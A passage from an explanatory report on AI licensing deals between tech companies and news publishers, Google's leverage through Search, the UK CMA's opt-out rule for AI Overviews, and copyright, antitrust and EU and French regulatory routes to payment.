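How AI companies pay publishers is also changing. People Inc describes its Meta agreement as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal" (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Piers North, Reach's chief executive, prefers his company's usage-based deal with Amazon because it gives Reach more control and shows how Amazon uses its work. But a usage fee is riskier for the publisher. If Alexa users stop asking about the news, Reach earns less from Amazon, while People Inc's fee from Meta should stay the same.

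Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, argues that the big deals are slowing and that AI companies are moving towards usage-based payments. One publishing executive told a London meeting that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. But Everything-PR lists two French media groups that signed with OpenAI in November 2026, and Davies reported Condé Nast's multi-year deal with Meta at the end of that month.

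Google is using contracts in the News AI pilot and variable payments in the AI contribution pilot. The FT seems to have chosen the more predictable income over a share in any growth.

### Why can Google bargain differently?

A publisher can refuse most AI companies by blocking their crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. People Inc told Pachal that tens of thousands of bots try to copy its websites every day and that it blocks all but 38. A publisher that blocks OpenAI's or Microsoft's AI crawler loses few readers, because chatbots send little traffic. A blocked company that wants the articles then has a reason to pay for them.

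Google's main crawler, Googlebot, copies pages for the search index that also feeds AI Overviews. In his 2024 letter, Rogerson said a publisher that blocked Googlebot would become invisible to the more than 90% of British people who used Google Search. The FT could turn down OpenAI's money and keep its articles out of ChatGPT, at least if OpenAI respected the block, but it could not block Googlebot to keep them out of AI Overviews and still expect people to find them through Google Search.

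| If the FT refuses a deal | OpenAI | Google, before the new UK controls |
|---|---|---|
| Can the FT block the crawler? | Yes, with little loss of traffic | Yes, but it disappears from Google Search |
| Can the company still use public FT pages? | Not if it respects the block | Yes, unless the FT leaves Search or limits what Google shows there |
| What does the company still need to buy? | Access to current articles and the archive | Direct feeds, extra rights and legal certainty |

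A paywall may not keep Google out, because many subscription sites let its crawler read the full text of their articles so that they appear for more searches. Google may therefore be paying such publishers mostly for permission to use the articles and a more convenient feed.

Blocking doesn't work perfectly against other companies either. According to Tinworth's notes, Slade gave the example of a single trial account that made 1.23 million requests for FT content in eight hours. Slade called this theft and asked for regulation to stop it. The more easily AI companies can get articles this way, or from brokers that copy the web and resell it, the less they need to pay the FT.

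Google also gains from pages that its answers never cite. Pachal cites research on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its answers. The other pages may still give the model context on the subject, and one of them may help answer the next question. A company that builds an index benefits from having as many pages as possible available, so a fee based only on visible use leaves out part of their value. On this point, a fixed fee for access suits Google's use of journalism better, provided it is high enough.

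Google's best defence of its terms is that it gives publishers traffic as well as money. It told Tobitt in 2024 that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day, which no AI rival can match. OpenAI has to offer mostly money because it can send publishers so few readers. But Google was already sending clicks before it had AI Overviews, and asked for no AI licence in return, so the traffic is weak evidence that it is paying for the new AI uses.

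### Who benefits from these deals?

Large publishers have done best so far. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that private deals go mainly to famous publishers, especially those able to sue. It describes local newspapers, non-English publishers and specialist outlets as "effectively absent" from the market. The threat of a lawsuit seems to help. Folha de S. Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025 and settled with a commercial deal the following year. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next told Ponsford that suing Google could cost hundreds of millions, which few publishers could contemplate.

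Even the publishers with deals may have gained less than they expected. According to Brookings, they used to get far more clicks from AI products than publishers without deals. That advantage had nearly vanished by the end of 2025, as click-through rates from AI products fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. Brookings also objects that Google and Microsoft reduce publishers' traffic with their AI products and then run the schemes that publishers turn to for replacement income. (Both companies donate to Brookings, so the criticism does not obviously serve its funders.)

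The commentary appeared in June 2026, and smaller publishers have found more buyers since then. Google's News AI pilot had admitted local American titles by October. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a scheme in which one licence covers many publishers, and payments depend on how an AI product uses their work and whether it credits them. An article used only to check a fact might earn a smaller amount, whereas Google's AI contribution pilot pays nothing for that use.

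More publishers are getting paid, but most of the reported money still goes to a few. News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta could together bring it about $100m a year, four times a generous estimate of what Google spends on its whole AI contribution pilot. Small sites can join that pilot without a lawyer if Google invites them.

Madhav Chinnappa, who spent 13 years helping to manage Google's publisher partnerships, told Ponsford that publishers should block crawlers together and sell access to their articles through a shared API for a subscription fee. They could still make individual deals. SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, gained more than 40 members in October 2026, including The New York Times and The Economist, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of its project leads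 is David Buttle, who predicted much of Google's strategy in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. Chinnappa's plan would give even small publishers some power over most AI companies, but it would work against Google only if publishers could refuse its AI without disappearing from its search results.

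## Can publishers keep their pages out of AI answers and stay in Google Search?

Since 31 August 2026, Google has let website owners anywhere withdraw a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing its place in the ordinary results. In the UK, the CMA requires Google to offer this choice. Some publishers have not opted out, partly because Google can still base an overview on other websites, and readers may not click through to any site after reading it.

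### What could a publisher do in February 2026?

When the FT announced its deal, every setting that Google offered either had no effect on AI Overviews or damaged a page's ordinary listing.

Google-Extended is a setting in a website's robots.txt file, where owners leave instructions for crawlers. A publisher can use it to withhold pages from Gemini model training and from grounding outside Search, such as in the Gemini app. Googlebot still copies the pages for the search index. The setting doesn't control whether a page can appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*.

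A tag called nosnippet keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removes the preview text under the headline in ordinary results. With this tag, the FT's investigation of the retailer would have appeared as only a headline, while rivals' listings would still have included some text about the hidden debt. A stronger tag, noindex, removes a page from Search altogether.

Connal called a separate control a "huge engineering project" because, she said, AI is "integral to how search works". She said Google wanted "simple, scalable tools". PPC Land reported that Paul Bannister of Raptive was unconvinced, since Google was spending "literally a trillion dollars on chips and power". But Connal had not said the work was impossible. Google began testing the control less than four months after her speech, so the work was either manageable or already well advanced.

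### What does the CMA require?

The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025. This means that Google has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The designation allows the CMA to set rules for how Google behaves, but it doesn't mean that the company broke the law.

On 28 January 2026, the CMA proposed a rule that would require Google to offer publishers an opt-out, and Google said the same day that it was exploring one. The consultation on the rule was two weeks old when Connal spoke. In its response of 18 March, Google said it was developing controls that would let sites leave the AI features in Search specifically. The CMA imposed the final rule, the publisher conduct requirement, on 3 June. It covers controls, transparency and attribution, and it gives the same rights to anyone who puts content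 on the web, whether a recipe blog or the FT.

The rule requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from grounding and from training, both in Search and outside it. Google must not lower a site's ranking or display its ordinary results differently because the owner has opted out. The CMA recognised that publishers might fear retaliation in other countries, so it also added a provision against that.

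Google is not allowed to bypass an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to copy the withheld pages. It is still allowed to use open-source datasets, though many publishers warned that these could contain the same articles. The CMA replied that anyone can use such datasets, which is true but doesn't help a newspaper whose articles are in one.

Publishers must be able to control grounding in Search by directory (a section of a website) and by individual page. The CMA thought more publishers would use the control if they didn't have to make a single choice for a website with mixed content. Google objected that page-level choices would require constant recrawling and give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offers comparable choices for other purposes.

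The CMA requires Google to explain how it uses publishers' content, report how often people see and click it in AI features, and label the visits that come from those features. A newspaper could then test Google's claim that AI Search sends "quality clicks" by checking in its own records whether these visitors read more or subscribe more often than others. The CMA didn't require separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google had argued that people move between the two so freely that separate counts would be misleading.

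Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach them. The CMA's draft guidance referred to content that makes a "significant contribution" to an answer, but the CMA dropped the phrase after Google objected that such content is inherently difficult to identify. Google was already testing payments for significant contributions in its AI contribution pilot. The two positions can be consistent, because a rough estimate may be good enough for a voluntary payment but not for a legal duty, though publishers in the pilot have reason to ask how accurate the estimates are.

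Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the decision. Google has until March 2027, nine months after the decision, to introduce the page-level choice.

### Why didn't the CMA require a separate crawler for AI?

Many publishers wanted Google to use one crawler for the search index and another for AI. A newspaper could then block the AI crawler, as it can block OpenAI's, and check its own server records to see whether the crawler had visited anyway. With a control in Search Console, Googlebot still copies every page, and the newspaper has to trust Google to respect its choice.

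The CMA concluded that the two remedies would be about equally effective. Even with separate crawlers, Google could pass a page from its search crawler to an AI system internally, so somebody would have to inspect Google's systems under either remedy.

Cost was the deciding factor. A second crawler covering the whole web would be a much larger undertaking than the specialised ones Google already runs. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, according to figures the CMA cites, while Google's other crawlers together made about 8%. Two publishers said the extra visits wouldn't noticeably burden their servers, but the CMA replied that small costs add up across the enormous number of sites in Google's index.

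The CMA relied partly on Google's cost estimates, which several respondents doubted, but Microsoft, a rival of Google in search, also thought a separate crawler would be disproportionate. The publishers' better argument was that, under the CMA's approach, they depend on Google's compliance reports and the regulator's checks to find out whether an opt-out works inside Google's systems.

### Does opting out remove articles from trained models?

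Under the CMA's guidance, the training control doesn't require Google to remove content it added to a model before the publisher opted out. Google had told the CMA that removal wouldn't be feasible.

Google must leave withheld articles out of later training, so the opt-out should matter more as new models replace old ones. It protects future articles better than an archive Google has already used.

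### What did Google launch?

Google announced its Search generative AI control in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, on the day of the CMA's decision. It first offered the control to a small group of UK websites. Some American website owners saw the setting in July, and Google finished the worldwide release on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

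Sites are included by default, but an owner can exclude a site in the Search Console settings. Google then stops linking to it in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, and stops using it to ground their answers. According to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, a change generally takes a few days to work, so a newspaper that wants to keep an exclusive out of these features would need to exclude the relevant section before publishing.

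| Setting | What the publisher withholds | Effect on the ordinary listing |
|---|---|---|
| noindex | The page, from all of Search | The listing disappears |
| nosnippet | The page's text, from snippets and AI Overviews | Only a headline and link remain |
| Google-Extended | Pages, from training and from grounding outside Search | None |
| Search generative AI control | Pages, from links and grounding in Search and Discover AI features | None, according to Google |

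A publisher that wants to keep its pages out of both AI training and AI Overviews has to use two settings, because the new control doesn't affect training. The CMA also let Google keep Google-Extended as a single switch for training and for grounding in the Gemini app, so a newspaper that refuses training also gives up grounding, even if it wants the links.

Owners can already make different choices for different sections. In Search Console, a newspaper can register its business section as a separate property under the main site, and the section follows the main site's setting unless somebody changes it. In October, Google added a notice about such exceptions, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*. Without the notice, an editor might exclude the whole site and not realise that a colleague had set the business section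 to stay in.

The CMA can enforce the choice only for AI answers shown to people in the UK, though publishers from any country can benefit there. In the United States, Google offers the control voluntarily. Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined in September 2025 to order an opt-out for publishers. Radsch (2026) recounts in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". She argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now supplies the evidence he lacked, though too late for that case.

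### Can opting out still cost a publisher its place in Search?

Keeping pages out of AI answers might also keep them out of some ordinary search features, because Google has started to put those features inside AI Overviews. NewzDash, a company that sells news-tracking data, looked at results for trending news that included a Top Stories box. The box was inside the AI Overview in 17.46% of the UK results and 15.5% of the US results. According to Search Engine Journal, NewzDash found no second Top Stories box elsewhere on those pages, but it didn't publish its sample sizes or dates.

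NewzDash's chief executive, John Shehata, expects a site that opts out to lose its place in these embedded boxes. Google had not confirmed this by early December. The CMA's ban on different treatment may not prevent it, because the ban covers only results outside the AI features. If Google moves more of the page into AI Overviews, the protected part could shrink even while Google follows the rule. The CMA says it is watching how Google changes Search.

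A publisher that opted out of AI answers would also give up some of the improvements that Connal promoted in February. Google has since added preferred sources and labels for readers' subscriptions to AI Overviews and AI Mode. If the FT opted out, its subscribers might no longer see labels there reminding them that they already pay for the FT.

### How many sites have opted out, and what happened to their traffic?

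No total for the use of these controls seems to be public. Google must include data on the use of each control in its compliance reports to the CMA, which are due every six months in the first year. The CMA expects to make Google publish at least a summary.

At a Press Gazette event on 30 June, speakers told publishers it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the opt-out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). By November, some publishers, including the Daily Mail and Trusted Reviews, were still waiting for click data before trying it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). Their caution was reasonable, since Connal herself had said in February that publishers needed data to make informed decisions, and Google released the control six months before the click data.

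One site that tested opting out estimated that AI features had supplied 21% of its Google clicks, and it saw a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings, according to *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026). If a site gets 1,000 clicks from Google, 210 of them from AI features, and regains a hypothetical 60 through ordinary results after opting out, it loses 150 clicks, or 15%. A single site can't show what would happen to a typical newspaper, but the test shows why a publisher might hesitate to opt out.

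This result is compatible with Agarwal and Sen's finding that overviews remove about 40% of clicks. Their experiment hid the whole overview, so people had to use the ordinary results. A publisher that opts out removes only its own pages and links, and the overview can still answer the reader's question without them. The experiment therefore measures how many clicks publishers lose to overviews, which may be far more than any one publisher can regain by opting out.

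Google added clicks and click-through rates to its AI reports on 1 December, two days before the CMA's deadline. It said that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported an early check of ten sites in which the click-through rate in AI features was less than half that in web search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, described the figures site owners were sharing as mixed.

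In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) examined a group of websites that he says is not a fair sample. The typical site got a noticeable minority of its search clicks from AI features, usually at a lower click-through rate than the site's average. Views in AI features rose on every site between the two periods he compared, but click-through rates fell on most of them.

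He also explains that the AI clicks in the new reports are the traffic a publisher puts at risk by opting out. The loss could be smaller, since some of those readers may arrive through ordinary results instead. Publishers also can't tell from the reports how many people read an AI answer without clicking on anything.

The page-level choice should allow a better test. From March 2027, a newspaper could exclude a random half of its new articles from AI features and compare search visits to the two halves. The result would include any clicks that moved to ordinary listings. But it would not show what would happen if the newspaper's rivals excluded their articles too.

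### Should the right to refuse raise the price of a licence?

The CMA expects the rule to strengthen publishers' negotiating position by changing what happens if there is no deal, and in principle it should. A newspaper that turned down Google's offer used to supply AI Overviews with its public pages anyway, so Google had little reason to pay for grounding. Once the newspaper can withhold its pages, Google has to offer enough to make it stay.

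Consider a newspaper that loses £2m a year because AI answers keep readers away. Google earns £5m a year from the answers that use this newspaper's kind of reporting. (Both figures are invented, as are the others in the table.)

| Situation | Effect of refusal on the newspaper | Effect of refusal on Google | Possible yearly fee for grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper cannot refuse | None | None | Close to zero |
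| It refuses, and its rivals do too | Gains £2m | Loses £5m | £2m to £5m |
| It refuses, but its rivals stay in | Loses £0.3m | Loses £0.5m | Zero to £0.5m |

If every newspaper refuses to let Google use its articles in AI answers, Google can't produce a good answer, and readers go back to clicking on articles. The newspaper would want at least £2m to give up those readers, and Google would pay up to £5m. But if its rivals stay in, Google can still answer from their articles. The newspaper then regains none of its lost readers and also loses £0.3m from its links in the answers. Google knows that the newspaper would be better off staying in, even without payment.

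A legal right to opt out doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma that a publishers' adviser described to Ponsford. The CMA gave the right to publishers everywhere so that those who opt out wouldn't lose readers to rivals who had no such choice. But rivals may still choose to stay in AI answers and get the clicks. As Search Engine Land points out, the control changes only which sites can appear in those answers. People will keep using them, and Google said in June that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

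Oxford researcher Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, a competition-law researcher at University College London and former Google engineer, argued before the final decision that an opt-out would neither protect publishers' businesses nor give them a meaningful choice. Their argument is weaker for a publisher that rivals can't easily replace, such as one with a specialist database or long product tests.

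Google can also make refusal more expensive. Tobitt wrote that it has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the News AI pilot if they opt out of AI Overviews. If the invented newspaper earned £1m a year from the pilot, opting out on its own would cost it £1.3m instead of £0.3m. The pilot's announced features are in Google News, so Google couldn't fairly justify the exclusion by saying it shouldn't have to pay for content withheld from AI Overviews. That would be fair only if the fee were just for AI Overviews. The CMA based the control partly on its power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use Google's AI services alongside Search. It is unclear whether the CMA would treat the reported threat as a breach.

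Google has reportedly been offering to buy permission for grounding and AI Mode, much as Buttle expected. This is the best sign that the right to refuse has some value, but there is no public evidence that Google's fees to publishers have risen since June.

The CMA plans to watch Google's deals with publishers for signs that the rule has strengthened publishers' position, and it may bring forward work on fair payment if needed. It will have to look at the terms of the deals as well as their number, because a deal may require the publisher to stay in AI Overviews.

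## Could Google be required to pay for news used in AI?

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ordered Google to pay for news used in its AI products. Three American lawsuits against the company have failed. The European Commission is still investigating how Google treats publishers, and the CMA may still propose payment terms in Britain. In France, publishers have complained to national and EU regulators, and legislators are considering a bill that would make copyright claims easier to prove.

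### How do the copyright and competition routes differ?

A copyright case depends on whether a use needs the owner's permission. If the FT sued over its investigation of the retailer, a court would ask whether Google had copied the article, for training or for grounding, and whether the law excused the copying. If Google had copied the article without a legal excuse, the FT could claim damages and demand a licence fee for future use. The same rules apply to every AI company.

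A competition case depends on whether a dominant company is using its power unfairly. The FT would argue that it had no real choice but to allow the copying, because refusing would have meant losing its place in Google Search. It wouldn't have to show that the copying was illegal. A start-up that copied the same article might infringe copyright, but it couldn't pressure the FT in this way.

Publishers may need both kinds of law. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that EU copyright law had already given publishers the right to refuse use of their work or demand a fee, but that Google's bargaining power had undermined that right. They wanted a mandatory licensing scheme instead of an opt-out.

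Google objected that the CMA's approach could put it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The CMA replied that its rule deals with problems caused by Google's position in search and is independent of the government's work on AI and copyright. That reply is reasonable because publishers could already block rivals' crawlers without disappearing from Google Search.

### What is Google's position on copyright?

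Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) on 25 June, according to *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* (Southern, 2026). In it, Google argues that training on public web pages should remain lawful in the United States as fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Google compares training to "an art student taking inspiration from walking through a gallery". In other countries, it relies on exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material.

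Google also thinks AI developers should let websites opt out of training through settings such as Google-Extended. It wants copyright disputes to focus on whether a particular output copies an existing work, and it wants outputs that do to be handled through takedown requests.

American judges weigh four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Google calls training "transformative" and "non-expressive", which mainly addresses purpose. It argues that a model learns from the text without republishing it.

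News publishers also face the difficulty that copyright doesn't protect facts. The FT owns the wording of its investigation but not the fact that the retailer hid a debt. An AI Overview could report the debt in new words and keep the reader from visiting the FT without the answer itself infringing copyright. The FT would then have to base a claim on the copying Google did to produce the answer, or turn to competition law.

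The gallery comparison also fits training better than grounding, where Google's system fetches the article again to answer a question. Google explicitly claims fair use only for training, and treats grounding as a subject for partnerships like the AI contribution pilot. It also pays for access to specialised, non-public content, so it could pay the FT for paywalled articles without conceding that it owes anything to a free website.

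Brooker (2026) covered the paper for Press Gazette in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*. The headline goes a little further than Google, which wrote that it was "exploring" such models and should recognise creators' wish for them, but not that the law should require payment. Brooker also recalled an industry executive's complaint that AI companies had ignored robots.txt instructions and scraped his site more than 12 million times in three months. An opt-out gives publishers little protection if AI companies can ignore it, though the complaint was about AI companies in general.

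Google describes training on public data as "legally protected", but the case law is less certain. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) recounts that in June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic had not broken the law by training Claude on copyrighted books, and that a week later authors lost a similar case against Meta. But by July 2026, PYMNTS had published an article titled *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*.

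### Why did the American lawsuits fail?

Penske Media sued Google under competition law instead, which CJR called "a new tack" after the June rulings. According to PPC Land, Penske argues that Google broke an old exchange, in which publishers supplied pages and Google sent them visitors, by using its search monopoly to make publishers supply content for AI as well, without paying for it. The education company Chegg had brought a similar case in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that month that Chegg's shares had lost a third of their value.

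Penske had to bring this complaint under existing American law. It accused Google of reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company supplies one thing only if the other side supplies something in return, and of tying, in which a company makes people take a second product to get the first. It also accused Google of unlawfully protecting and extending its monopoly.

Google replied that it had never made the agreement that reciprocal dealing requires (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*). It also argued that AI Overviews were an improvement to Search, not a separate product, and that publishers could leave the index. Search Engine Journal reported that Jason Kint, who attended the hearing, thought Judge Amit Mehta seemed unreceptive to Google's account.

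Mehta nevertheless dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. He wrote that the companies had described only an expectation of traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement", as quoted in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026). He also found that they had not shown that AI Overviews was a separate product and had defined the market too vaguely, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026). He did not rule on the state-law claims, so Penske may be able to take those to a state court.

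At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google treats publishers fairly. Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, describes a gap between worries about monopoly power and what federal law covers. The ruling left the copyright question open because Penske had not sued for infringement.

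By early April 2026, two small newspaper publishers had lost a broader case before the same judge. Helena World Chronicle, from Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers, from Mississippi, had sued on behalf of American news publishers. In the *Memorandum Opinion* of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta recorded their claim that Google supplies 95% of publishers' search traffic. For Emmerich, the next two search engines supplied 0.17% and 0.15%. The publishers said this dependence let Google "coerce them to supply news, without pay".

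Mehta held that the publishers could not sue over Google's search monopoly, however much it had hurt them. The law requires a private plaintiff to have been injured in the market where competition was restrained. The publishers argued that they supplied content to Google's index and bought search traffic, but he rejected both descriptions.

Their claim about a separate market for online news had weaknesses too. They estimated Google's share at 66% by counting 767.8 billion visits to Google and YouTube over a year, many of which must have been by people who weren't looking for news. Mehta sided with Google "across the board", according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*.

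News coverage does not appear to mention an appeal by Penske. The US government's own case against Google's search monopoly is on appeal, and both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. That appeal could change the restrictions on Google, but it can't directly result in a fee for publishers.

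### What could regulators in Europe do?

The European Commission opened its investigation on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and gives itself access to content that rival AI developers can't get. EU law forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair trading conditions, even without an agreement, so the complaint that failed in Washington could succeed before the Commission.

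In August 2026 the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what commercial factors would influence their decision (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Responses were due by 28 August (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, 2026). Google finished releasing the opt-out three days after the deadline, so some publishers probably had to judge it before they could try it.

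Their answers matter because Google can now argue that publishers are free to refuse. If the Commission accepts this, it might close the case or settle for improvements to the opt-out control, without ordering Google to pay publishers. If it finds that refusing still harms publishers too much, the opt-out alone won't be enough.

Google launched its AI search features in France on 22 July 2026, much later than in most large countries. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups added to the case in October by sending the Commission evidence from that launch. Their complaint covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Burnod (2026) in *Google AI Overview*. Because the features launched on a single known date, publishers can compare traffic before and after it, although other changes that summer could affect the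 result.

The investigation was still open at the end of October, and the Commission has no legal deadline to finish it. Rijo notes that the Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue. Publishers wouldn't receive any of the fine, but they could benefit if the Commission made Google change its terms, or if they used the decision to claim damages in national courts.

France may offer publishers a shorter route to payment because its 2019 law already gives them a right to be paid when their content is displayed. In March 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence fined Google €250m, partly because it had trained Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, on press articles without telling the publishers. The authority did not decide whether the right to payment covers AI.

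The French competition authority may now have to decide whether Google must pay for news used in AI Overviews. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported that French daily newspapers filed a complaint seeking such payment less than three weeks after the July launch. Their request echoes a July ruling against Meta, according to Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026). In the earlier dispute over display, the authority ordered Google to negotiate, then 15 months later fined it €500m.

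### What would the French bill change?

France's Darcos bill would create a legal presumption that AI developers have used copyrighted cultural content, according to La Lettre's *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026). The bill was due to return to the National Assembly in November 2026.

A French newspaper that suspects a company of training a model on its archive may be unable to prove it, because only the company knows what was in the training data. Under the bill, a court would start by assuming that the company had used the archive, and the company would have to show otherwise. A company that couldn't do so would have more reason to buy a licence. But the presumption wouldn't set a price, and the newspaper might still have to show that the use required permission.

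Sébastien Missoffe, who runs Google France, invited members of parliament and other decision-makers to an event in Paris on 24 November, soon after the bill's return. La Lettre described the event as an attempt to present Google as a partner to the creative sector. In that kind of lobbying, Google can point to its paid partnerships as evidence that creators don't need a new law.

### Will the CMA require fair payment?

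The CMA's first rule lets publishers refuse AI uses but doesn't set a price. In January 2026, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to do more about "fair and reasonable terms".

Some respondents, including DMG Media and the consumer group Which?, wanted the CMA to move faster. They doubted that an opt-out would get publishers a fair price. In its June decision, the CMA said it would bring the work forward "if needed", and referred to Google's plans to put more AI into Search. It didn't say what would show that the work was needed.

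The original timetable is also unclear. Twelve months counted from the January announcement would end in January 2027, less than two months after most of Google's duties take effect. If the CMA wants a full year of evidence with the rule in effect, it will have to wait until December 2027, when some of the reported two-year contracts would be close to expiring.

The CMA could go further under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it require a designated company to trade on fair and reasonable terms. If Google broke such a requirement over payment and ordinary enforcement didn't work, the CMA could ask each side for a final offer and choose between them.

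Suppose a newspaper asks for £4m a year, Google offers £1m, and the CMA thinks £2m would be fair. It would probably choose Google's offer, which is closer. The newspaper would have done better to ask for £2.5m. Because the CMA can't split the difference, each side has a reason to make a moderate offer, and many would probably settle before the CMA had to choose. (The figures are invented.)

### Are Google's deals meant to prevent such rules?

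Buttle and other critics think Google is paying publishers partly to avoid regulation and lawsuits. Google's programmes grew while legal pressure was increasing.

| Period | Legal pressure | Google's dealings with publishers |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | The CMA publishes a list of possible measures on search | Google approaches news outlets about AI licensing |
| September 2025 | Penske sues | Tests of the AI contribution pilot begin after late September |
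| December 2025 | The Commission opens its investigation on the 9th | Google announces the News AI pilot on the 10th |
| January–February 2026 | The CMA proposes an opt-out | Connal promises more deals |
| June 2026 | The CMA imposes its rule | Google reportedly seeks broad rights from pilot members |
| September–October 2026 | Mehta dismisses the Penske and Chegg cases | The News AI pilot passes 400 publications |

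Google had been talking to news outlets since at least July and can't have signed nine publishers in a day, although the two announcements in December 2025 look suspicious together. It might have chosen the announcement date with the investigation in mind. The timing could also be a coincidence, because so many cases and consultations were under way that almost any deal would have come soon after one of them.

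Google may have reasons other than regulation to pay publishers. OpenAI and Amazon also pay them, although neither has Google's power in search. All three companies may want better products, protection from copyright claims, or both.

The timing of the autumn 2026 deals doesn't settle the matter either. If Google wanted the deals only to protect itself from American lawsuits, it had less reason to sign CNN and Axios after winning in court. But it had probably negotiated many of the October contracts before the ruling. Renewals will be more informative, especially if Google cuts its offers only in countries where the legal threat has faded.

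Google's internal documents would be better evidence of motive. They could show whether Google set each publisher's fee by how likely the publisher was to sue, which would support the critics, or by how often Google's products used its articles, which would support Google. Penske might have obtained such documents if its case had continued, but Mehta dismissed it before the two sides exchanged evidence. The CMA can still demand information from Google.

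The contracts could also help outsiders judge whether legal risk affects what Google pays. Suppose two newspapers had similar audiences and supplied similar amounts of useful material. If Google paid the one in France three times as much as the one in a country with no pending case, legal risk would be a likely reason. The no-sue clauses that Ponsford's sources described are also evidence, but what they show depends on their scope. A company that buys a licence normally wants a promise that the seller won't sue over the licensed use. A ban on complaints to regulators or on unrelated lawsuits would suggest that Google was paying for more than articles.

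The deals could delay regulation, whether or not Google intended them to, because the CMA is watching them for signs that its rule works. If many publishers sign, the case for payment terms may look weaker, even if they signed because they felt they had no alternative.

### Could the deals help publishers in court?

Licensing deals may strengthen a copyright claim because judges consider how copying affects the market for a work. When a company copies work it could have licensed, the owner loses a fee. But if every lost fee counted, no unpaid use could be fair, since an owner can always say it would have charged. Courts therefore tend to ask whether a real licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

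In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court ruled against an oil company whose scientist had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the publishers' lost licence fees as harm, partly because companies already had a convenient way to pay for such copies. News publishers could use the growing number of AI licences to make a similar argument. But the two judges who ruled in the Anthropic and Meta cases in June 2025 declined to count lost fees for AI training, so the argument may not persuade every court.

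How Google describes what it is buying could therefore matter. If it pays only for direct feeds, paywalled text and display rights, its contracts aren't evidence that anyone needs a licence to train on public pages. But publishers could cite the contracts as evidence that permission to train has a price if they include the training permissions that The Information and Ponsford reported. Google could reply that it paid to avoid a lawsuit it expected to win, as companies often do.

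The contracts might matter in competition cases too. Mehta faulted Penske for failing to show an agreement, and a member of the News AI pilot has a written one. If Google made staying in AI Overviews a condition of that contract, as it has reportedly threatened to do, the publisher could show a judge the clause. But the publisher would also have accepted Google's money and might have promised not to sue.

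Low payments now could reduce the damages publishers receive if they win in court. A court calculating damages may consider what willing buyers have paid for similar rights, and Google could then point to the websites that accepted less than $1,000.
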